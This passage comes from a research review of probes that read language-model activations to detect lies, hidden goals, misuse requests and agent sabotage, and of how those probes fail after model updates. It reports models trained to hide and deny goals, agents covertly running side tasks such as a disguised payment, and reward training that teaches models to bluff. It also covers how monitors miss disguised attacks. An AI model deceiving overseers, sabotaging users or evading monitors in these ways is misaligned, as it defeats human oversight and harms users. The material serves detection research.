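When comparing probes across prompts or models, a researcher can keep one probe frozen or refit it for each condition, and the two methods can lead to different conclusions. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen versions of the instruction to lie to rivals, varying in wording and force, without changing the model's weights. He fitted a probe on ally trials under one version and froze it. On each of the other 14 versions, he compared the frozen probe with one refitted on that version's own ally trials.

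On rival trials, the frozen probe's AUROC stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, while the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials. The activations were identical, so the whole difference came from the probe, even though the low refitted scores make it look as if some instructions had reversed the truth signal. Both probes had been perfect on new ally trials, so the usual held-out test would not have revealed the problem.

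Whether a frozen or a refitted probe is the better measure depends on the question. A refitted probe shows whether the information is still there, and a frozen one shows whether an existing detector still works. When Jayabahu moved frozen probes to a version of the game in which the model had to work out the bit, AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Haller and colleagues' results concern whether the information is still there, and the failures of Azaria and Mitchell's probes on negated sentences mostly concern whether an existing detector still works.

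### What recovering the bit establishes

The main weakness of the game is that the system prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may only be detecting information copied from the prompt rather than anything the model worked out. In Gemma, the probe could already recover the bit perfectly at layer 4 of 42.

The version in which the model infers the bit partly addresses this. A prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit is 0, but the prompt doesn't say so. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, so it wasn't copying a stated answer. However, this model was instructed to lie rather than trained to. It lied to rivals only 54.5% of the time and gave allies the wrong answer in more than a quarter of trials. Jayabahu tried three times to train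 a model to lie reliably about an inferred bit and failed each time.

Recovering the bit also doesn't show that the model uses the recovered direction. Jayabahu steered the trained Gemma model along this direction by up to 1.35 times the typical length of the activation vector, but at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. In a Gemma model that had only been told to lie, the ally-fitted direction changed the answers much more than the recovered direction did, although it was a less accurate indicator of the truth.

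The game has one-letter answers and a single kind of lie. Jayabahu doesn't claim that overlapping labels caused the earlier failures, such as the 0.374 on MASK. His remedy also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught in a lie may not have.

### Training on many kinds of falsehood

One response is to collect false statements from many other situations and hope that a probe trained on them transfers. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts for this purpose in *Telling FIBS*. Many add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation. The assistant's first answer may be honest or deceptive, and so may its reply to the question. "Yes" is therefore honest in some transcripts and a lie in others, and an honest confession can follow a lie. Like Jayabahu's rival trials, these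 combinations separate properties that would be correlated in a simpler dataset, here the honesty of the reply, its wording, and the honesty of the first answer.

In nearly all the training transcripts, the falsehood contradicts something in the conversation or a well-known fact. For a harder test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight models that they or others had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another, so the text alone couldn't show whether it was a lie.

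AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for two models with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to do badly at mathematics. Cooney and colleagues got much worse results with earlier probes on seven of the same models. The varied training data may explain the improvement, but the new probes also read several layers and many tokens at once, and each was fitted to the activations of the model it tested.

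The activations may have held no more information than the output. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the models whether they had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

### When does a decodable truth count as a belief?

Calling an answer a lie implies that the model believes something else. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet, each to some degree, to count as a belief.

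The first is accuracy. A probe's readings should be mostly right on plain matters where we expect the model to have true beliefs, since those beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. But accuracy alone can't identify a belief, because test sets have to consist of settled facts, for which "true" largely coincides with "easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners". Jayabahu's ally-fitted probe, for example, was perfect on ally trials but reversed on rivals.

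Coherence requires a probe's readings to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is reworded. This can be tested without an answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a probe shouldn't rate both "even" and "odd" as true. Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed this test on negated statements. Haller and colleagues' results are less direct evidence, because they fitted a new probe to each form of wording and didn't test whether a single probe would give the same verdict across wordings. Burns and colleagues built their method on a form of coherence, but coherence alone doesn't show that a probe tracks the model's beliefs, because many other properties are coherent too, such as whether most Westerners believe a statement.

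Uniformity means that the same method of reading should work across subjects. A truth direction that flips between geography and arithmetic counts as two methods. Herrmann and Levinstein give a practical motive for this condition, which is to read beliefs on questions where nobody has the answer. Natarajan and colleagues' probes do poorly by this standard. Jayabahu's probe for the inferred bit did better, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 in the later layers on prompts about new subjects, but those prompts all required the same kind of comparison. A more complicated probe could still meet the condition if it worked consistently, so the results on hidden goals are the most encouraging here.

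The last condition is that the model should rely on the representation as a person relies on a belief. If a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it should recommend something else when researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. The condition doesn't require honesty, since a liar also does better with true beliefs. A model that lies to every rival in Jayabahu's game must use the true bit somewhere in its computation, but the steering results don't show that it uses the direction the probe found.

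Even a large steering effect would have been ambiguous, because Jayabahu steered every trial in the same direction, which might only have made one answer more likely. A better test would reverse the recovered bit both in trials with allies and in trials with rivals. If the model uses the bit as a belief, it should then give false answers to allies and true answers to rivals.

Hollinsworth and colleagues use a looser standard because they need labels to train a probe. They count a model as believing a statement if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once someone removes the pressure to say otherwise, or if the model's training required it to learn that the statement is true. By this standard, Gemma believes the secret bit simply because the system prompt states it, though the question is still open by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard.

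The choice of standard affects how researchers interpret a detector's failures. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity, since showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe it is blue, might have changed its belief, or might have learned to produce the words by reflex.

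To address this, they looked for the belief in other behaviour. They asked the models with a gender secret to translate sentences into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender, and gave them similar tasks. The versions built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the gender they had been trained to assume in 78% of cases. This is evidence from outside the probe that the models held a belief, or something like one.

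Such evidence matters most when a probe fails. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with users on a free plan. The probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC of 0.997 for business customers but only 0.75 for free users, where it flagged 2% of the false denials. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal. That may be right, but the scores would be the same if the probe had simply stopped working for free users.

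## How useful are these probes for oversight?

To help people oversee a model, a probe has to find enough of the bad cases without raising too many false alarms or using much compute. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have built probes into the systems that screen requests for help with cyberattacks and weapons. Researchers have also tested probes on agents that sabotage their users' work.

### What a probe costs

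Probes are attractive mainly because they add little computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe reading 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

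The cost of a text monitor also depends on how often it reads the transcript. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates this cost from the tokens the monitor reads and writes, at prices that differ about tenfold between cheap and expensive models. If an agent's transcript has 100 messages of 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once processes 50,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole transcript after every message processes about 2.5 million, unless it can reuse earlier computation. A probe can score each token as the model produces it, which also lets a system stop a reply partway through.

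A probe also doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, which can leave out things that influenced the answer, as it did for the forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied.

However, probes need upkeep that text monitors don't. Developers can reuse a text filter across models, but a probe is tied to one version of one model (*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, 2026).

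### Short training prompts and very long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a prompt. Detection is hard because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

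The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them short. They built the long test prompts by surrounding a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones.

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens dilutes the signal in long prompts. Suppose that each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt the average is 2, so a probe with a threshold of 0 flags it. In a 100,000-token prompt with the same request, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses it. An attention probe, which learns to give informative tokens more weight, had the same problem because the small weights on hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens added up.

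Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average avoids dilution but causes false alarms, since any one of a million tokens could have a stray high score. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose a design that takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

The table compares several detectors. "Disguised attacks" are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story.

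| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
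| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the resources. A better probe design gave most of the benefit without that increase. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, found designs that performed about as well.

The selected probe missed twice as many disguised attacks as the text monitor. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. The probes also classified only prompts, so they couldn't detect a harmful reply to an innocent-looking request.

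The researchers then combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system accepted the probe's decision when the probe's score was very low or very high, and sent the remaining prompts, fewer than a tenth of the total, to Gemini. The combined system had a lower overall error than Gemini alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy, because the error bars overlapped and the researchers compared possible thresholds on the test data.

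### When harmful cases are rare

Kramár and colleagues' measure of overall error gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A probe catches 90% of the harmful ones (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

true alarms = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

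Fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations is harmful. If the service blocked every flagged conversation, it would block about 111 harmless ones for each harmful one.

A second-stage check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose a classifier that uses more compute reads only the flagged conversations, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. This leaves 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, and the classifier reads only about 1% of the traffic.

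That calculation assumes that the probe's false alarms are no more likely than other harmless conversations to trigger the classifier. In practice they often will be, because some harmless questions, such as a chemistry student's, can trigger both. The third row below assumes that the classifier wrongly confirms 10% of the probe's false alarms. The last row uses 1% again, but with a looser probe that catches 99% of harmful conversations and flags 5.5% of harmless ones.

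| System | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Conversations sent to second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | None |
| Probe and classifier, independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% | 10,089 |
| Probe and classifier, shared errors | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 10,089 |
| Looser probe and classifier, independent errors | 89 | 550 | 14% | 55,094 |

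The second-stage classifier can't recover a harmful conversation that the probe missed. Setting the probe to flag more conversations reduces these misses, but it gives the classifier more work and produces more false alarms after both stages.

AUROC is a poor guide to performance here because it averages over all false positive rates, including ones too high for any service to accept. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), therefore compared detectors only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Its best cheap probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Used as the first of two stages, the cheapest of these probes cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy, though the cost figures were illustrative. The people who wrote the test attacks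 were not trying to fool these probes, and an attacker who could reliably do so would also avoid the second stage.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic later tested a two-stage system against deliberate attack. The system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe uses activations from every layer to score the reply as the model writes it.

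Scoring a reply as it appears complicates training, because the labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless question and only one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for the shared opening, which is harmless in both. The researchers avoided this by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe rates as most harmful:

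weight of token t = exp(z_t) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

Here z is the probe's score before the sigmoid, averaged over 16 tokens. If a conversation had only two such scores, −3 for the opening and 3 for the dangerous part, their weights would be about 0.002 and 0.998, so the opening would hardly count. In a harmless conversation, a confident false alarm gets a large weight, so training teaches the probe to avoid such false alarms.

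When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%.

The table compares it with three earlier versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

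| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest benefit is reduced computation. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first generation added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, and the new system adds about 1%. The evidence for better protection is weaker. The new system's vulnerability rate is based on one success in about 198,000 attempts, and one success is too few to show that the system is safer than the version without a probe. The new system also refused slightly more traffic than that version. If 100 in a million requests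 were harmful, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals, at least 400 of them mistaken.

The probe seems to add information as well as save money. In about 7,000 recorded exchanges with people trying to break the safeguards, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone or combining two text classifiers. The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, which would help explain the gain. But the probe alone flagged more harmless science questions than the text classifiers did.

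### Sabotage by agents

Misuse filters look for harmful requests from users, but an agent can also act against its user. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether their probes for false statements could also catch this. In one test environment, SHADE-Arena, the system prompt gave the agent a hidden side task in half of the runs. For example, one user asked an agent to repay friends for a holiday, and the agent also scheduled a payment of 5,000 to another account and labelled it "resort fees".

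After every action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer "No" and recorded the probe's score, then did the same with "Yes". The difference between the two scores measured how much the denial looked like a lie. A separate model marked where each agent began its side task, and every step from then on counted as sabotage.

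For Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen agent, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. In a second environment, BashArena, the probe reached 0.980 and the text monitor 0.976. The probe's advantage was clearer at a false positive rate of 1%, where it caught 73% of the sabotage on the same BashArena steps, while the text monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, caught 35%.

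The comparison favoured the probes because the text monitors could read neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, while the agent's activations could carry information about the side task directly from that prompt. Detecting the side-task instruction may explain part of the probes' lead, although it could not have produced a perfect score alone, because steps before the sabotage began counted as negatives. A probe would have no such instruction to detect if an agent developed a harmful goal by itself.

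Safety filters also blocked some of the commercial monitors. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to assess about half of the Qwen agent's sabotage steps and 5% of its other steps. The researchers counted each refusal as a maximum suspicion score, which made it impossible to set a threshold with a 1% false positive rate. GPT-6.1 Sol, another commercial monitor, had few refusals with the agent Kimi K3. It caught 65.1% of that agent's sabotage on SHADE-Arena, and the best probe caught 64.5%.

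Probes worked better on more capable models, up to a point. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 14% of the sabotage by the 2-billion-parameter Qwen agent, 75% by the 27-billion-parameter agent and 73% by the largest. But the agents produced different transcripts, and the smallest rarely attempted its side task, so clearer internal signals may not explain the whole gain. More training data also helped, with no sign of levelling off at about 153,000 examples.

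Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes for any risky deployment, but warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. Their 1% rate applies to single steps, and a SHADE-Arena run averages about 31 steps. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in an honest run would be

1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 27%

A false-alarm rate that seems low for one step could still interrupt a large share of honest work. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower that share.

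### When the model's output is a better guide

The case for probes is weaker for ordinary factual errors. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with output confidence, a score computed from token probabilities, in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The models answered 500 trivia questions. The table shows AUROCs for detecting wrong answers.

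| Model | Best probe | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Output confidence did better than the probes in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, even though the researchers reported each probe at its best position. It also takes no extra computation, because a model already computes these probabilities when it generates text. But the probes read only the last token of the prompt and the first four tokens of the answer. Orgad and colleagues got much better results by locating the exact answer, so output confidence may not always be better, but the experiment does show that a developer should try it first.

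Roy and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by steering each model along the probe's direction at the last token of the prompt, using six strengths. No wrong answer became right in any of the seven models. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or steering at a single token may be too limited. The models may also often not have known the right answer, in which case steering towards "correct" could not have supplied it.

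A probe's advantage over output confidence is that it can give a warning before the model writes anything. A system could then look up sources or send the question to a stronger model. For Qwen2.5-7B, this early signal had an AUROC of only 0.63. A text classifier can also give a warning before the model answers, and in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia experiment it usually beat the probe on familiar kinds of question.

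### Which uses can tolerate the errors

Probe errors do the least harm in routing. If a probe wrongly sends an easy question to a stronger model, the user still gets an answer and the service pays a little more. Errors do more harm when a probe decides whether the model abstains, because each false alarm withholds a correct answer, but a developer can measure that loss and set the threshold accordingly.

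An imperfect score also works well for prioritising review. If reviewers can read 1,000 transcripts a day, the score only needs to rank the worst cases near the top. In the example with a million conversations, harmful cases are about 90 times as common among the probe's 10,089 alarms as among all conversations. A flag is then only a reason to look closer, as the feature activations were in Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview.

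Automatic intervention needs stronger evidence than a high detection score. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a critic (a model that judges an agent's work) with an AUROC of 0.94 whose interventions could still lower the agent's success rate. Developers would therefore have to test the intervention itself before letting a probe stop an agent.

Certifying that a model is honest is much harder, because it relies on the absence of an alarm. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model has a hidden goal or not. The model denies having one, and the probe doesn't flag the denial. How much this should reassure the auditor depends on how often the probe misses such lies. For the model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to promote Bird Labs, the probe flagged 94% of false denials to business customers and 2% of true ones. With those rates, the chance of a hidden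 goal falls from 50% to about 6%:

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.98) ≈ 0.06

With free users, the probe flagged only 2% of false denials, the same as its false positive rate. The chance of a hidden goal then stays at 50%:

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.98) = 0.50

An auditor examining an unfamiliar model would see no alarm in either case, and wouldn't know which calculation applied.

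## What does ordinary further training do to the signal?

A probe that works on a model may fail after further training, even if nobody meant to change the signal it reads. The stages that follow pretraining, called post-training, include supervised fine-tuning (which teaches the model to imitate example answers), preference training such as DPO, and reinforcement learning. Companies that use the model may then fine-tune it again. None of this training uses the probe's score, so it doesn't directly push the activations toward values that make the probe fail.

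Further training can affect the signal in three ways. It can destroy the information, move it so that a frozen probe (one fitted before the training) misreads it, or leave it in place while the model stops acting on it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure the trained model with a refitted probe and the frozen probe, and also check the model's own answers.

| What happened to the information | Refitted probe | Frozen probe | Model's answers |
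|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Fails | Fails | Usually worse |
| Moved | Works | Fails | May be as good as before |
| In place but unused | Works | Works | Worse |

If the refitted probe fails, a more complex probe might still find the information. Overlapping labels can also make the refitted probe's results misleading, as they did in Jayabahu's game.

### A reward that teaches a model to bluff

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a case in which a model's answers became worthless while its activations still separated right from wrong. They gave small Qwen models logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple rule language. Each puzzle has facts, rules and a goal. For example, if the facts are p1 and p2, and the rules say that p1 and p2 together give p3 and that p3 gives p4, then the goal p4 is derivable. If the last rule instead requires p6, which nothing gives, p4 is underivable.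 The researchers built the puzzles in such pairs, with the same facts and number of rules, so that a model can't use length to tell them apart.

The model has to support its answer with a proof that the goal is derivable or with a complete list of everything that is. A program checks this evidence and pays a reward:

- 1 for "derivable" with a valid proof
- b for "derivable" without a valid proof
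- r for "underivable" with a valid list
- 0 for "underivable" with an invalid list

The reward b is a deliberate flaw that imitates a real problem in code review. Tests can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none, so a reward based on tests also rewards a model for calling a buggy program correct when the tests miss the bug. Datalog doesn't have this problem, because both answers can be proved. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only valid evidence, the models stayed honest, answering "underivable" on 90% to 99.5% of underivable puzzles.

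On an underivable puzzle, the bluff "derivable" always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the list is valid, which happens with probability p. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each puzzle and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. So the simplest prediction is that honesty survives when

p × r / b > 1

One of the starting models had p = 0.77, and a bluff earned b = 0.6. With r = 0.621, an honest attempt earns 0.48 on average, which is 0.80 times what a bluff earns. All the runs with this reward collapsed, and the models called every underivable puzzle derivable. With r = 0.831, the ratio is 1.07, and the models ended up 94% to 96% honest.

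Derivable puzzles complicate this, because "derivable" is the right answer there and learning to give it carries over to the underivable ones. The full condition for a training step to increase honesty is

p̃ × r / b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the current success rate, weighted towards puzzles on which the model still gives both answers, and κ measures the pull from derivable puzzles. This pull is strong at first and fades once the model answers them consistently. In runs with a ratio just above 1, the model therefore became less honest before it recovered.

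The success rate can also change during training. At a ratio of 0.95, bluffing earns more reward at first, but practice makes the honest attempts more successful. If they improve quickly enough, they earn more than bluffing before the model stops making them. Honesty fell sharply in all four runs at this ratio, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In a control, the researchers rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, so improving at them did not increase the reward. Honesty collapsed in all four of those runs.

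Across seven combinations of task and starting model, including two models that reviewed Python code, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. But a higher reward for honesty isn't always better. At a ratio of 3, the two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before the training.

### Why the ranking can survive when the cutoff fails

Before the reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the last token of the prompt. It classified 99% of new puzzles correctly. They then applied the same frozen probe to the ten collapsed models from the same starting model. Its AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, although these models now called almost every puzzle derivable.

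The same probe was only 51% to 73% accurate with its original cutoff, which counts a score above 0 as "derivable". In the collapsed models, average scores were 22 to 27 for derivable puzzles and 2 to 13 for underivable ones. In models that stayed honest, the underivable averages were between −18 and −9. So the training had raised the average scores of underivable puzzles above the cutoff, but they were still lower than those of derivable puzzles.

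Suppose two underivable puzzles score −12 and −8 before training, and two derivable ones score 22 and 26. If training moves the underivable scores to 6 and 10, every derivable puzzle still scores above every underivable one, so the AUROC is still 1. But all four scores are now above the cutoff of 0, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. A new cutoff of 16 would fix this, but finding it requires the trained model's scores on some labelled puzzles. Someone who looked only at the old probe's accuracy might conclude that the information was gone. If they looked only at its AUROC, they might keep using a detector that no longer worked.

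Refitted probes were at least 97.5% accurate on the collapsed models, so the information wasn't lost. Most of it also stayed on the old direction, so the problem was mainly that the models didn't use it. Bottman and Oblomkov call the collapse bluffing because they conclude that the model still represents the truth.

The probe may instead have learned to read the model's inclination towards one answer, since the right answer and the model's answer were nearly always the same before the training. If training made "derivable" more likely on every puzzle by a similar amount, underivable puzzles would still have lower scores, even though the model now always answered "derivable". The small Qwen model that answered "YES" to all of Villuri and colleagues' questions had this kind of information in its output probabilities. Comparing the frozen probe with the probabilities of the two answers would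 show whether the activations hold any information beyond those probabilities. The models are also small, at 3 billion parameters for the puzzles, and the probe results come from a single synthetic task.

### Other cases where the model stops using the information

Supervised fine-tuning can have a similar effect. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions, after which it made up answers to unanswerable questions much more often. Probes trained on the original model still separated answerable from unanswerable questions well in the fine-tuned one. The model became much more honest again after only 60 training steps on examples of admitting ignorance.

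The quick recovery is only suggestive, because 60 steps might be enough to teach a new habit of refusing odd-looking questions. The probes may likewise detect what an unanswerable question looks like. Shi and colleagues' repair method provides better evidence. It restores the weights that matter most for honesty and least for the new task to their values before fine-tuning, then adjusts them to fit the rest of the network. On questions about concepts that don't exist, this raised the score for recognising unanswerable questions (F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are right) from 35 to 72. Accuracy on the new task barely changed (30.3% compared with 30.65%). The method therefore reversed much of the damage without erasing what the model had learned.

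*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed an Olmo model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's recall of information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while refitted probes for the same information showed no trend. The study tested memory, not self-evaluation, and could have missed a small decline in the probes.

Clear examples of lost information are harder to find, and post-training often makes information easier to read. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted truth probes to OLMo-3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Regardless of how many labelled examples they had, the probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions than on the originals.

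### When the information moves

The angle between an old and a new probe direction can be a misleading measure of whether the old probe still works. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared a 600-million-parameter Qwen model with a version that had gone through GRPO. Probes that distinguished reasoning problems from factual questions had an AUROC of 1.00 in both models, but the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.445. Each model had its own probe, so the result doesn't show that the old probe would have failed on the new model. Word frequencies alone reached an AUROC of 0.99 on this task, and when a task is this easy, many directions can do it perfectly.

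In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four pretrained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was trained on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger reasoning model. The direction from safe to unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

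Geometry helps explain this. If a direction rotates by 30°, the old direction still captures cos 30°, or about 87%, of the separation between the two groups, which can be enough to rank them. The probes' faults also persisted. On a separate test set, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* found less reassuring results when it tested frozen probes for four properties on two models after 12 kinds of update. It counted a probe as stale if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, made only 1% to 3% of probes stale. Fine-tuning with small add-on sets of weights made 43% to 54% stale, and about one in seven probes fell below an AUROC of 0.70.

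Whether a probe became stale depended as much on the property it detected as on the update. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for private information became stale, compared with 36% of those for harmfulness and 8% of those that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. This last group used XSTest, the same set of requests on which Tsatsos trained his, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos's result may not extend to other properties.

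AUROC also understates the practical damage. The harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC, but the share of harmful requests they caught at a false positive rate of 1% fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

Most of the information had moved and was not lost. In a sample of 42 cases, retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Retraining takes new labels, but there is a cheaper repair that doesn't:

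1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models.
2. Fit a map that turns the new model's activations into the old model's.
3. Apply this map to new activations before giving them to the frozen probe.

This method repaired all 111 stale cases in a targeted test. A case counted as repaired if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC, which is a fairly lenient standard, but the probes for private information and harmfulness returned to about their original scores. The method requires keeping a copy of the old model, and someone has to check for staleness.

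The study tested one update at a time, so it doesn't show how quickly a probe degrades over a series of model versions. It recommends rechecking probes after every round of fine-tuning, starting with those most likely to fail. A predictor that used only information from before the update ranked probes by this risk reasonably well.

### What post-training does to calibration

Training can also change a model's calibration, which is how well its output reflects its chance of being right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for the finding that post-training can worsen calibration even when accuracy improves.

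*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation and tests it in more than 650 evaluations. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered directly, but post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family of Mistral models, the version trained with DPO was badly calibrated, while the version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed closer to the original.

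The explanation comes from what each kind of training rewards. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is right, but the first is right 60% of the time. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text, and the average penalty is lowest when the first answer gets a probability of 0.6. Now suppose the model instead earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and gives the first answer with probability q:

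expected reward = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest when q = 1, so the model should always give the first answer. Its output then implies certainty about an answer that is right 60% of the time. The activations need not lose information about the real odds for this to happen.

Recent experiments mostly suggest that reinforcement learning and DPO make a model's confidence less reliable. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on identical data with different methods and got good calibration from supervised fine-tuning but worse calibration from reinforcement learning and DPO. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that these later training stages increased confident errors in Llama and Mistral models by a factor of up to 13.7.

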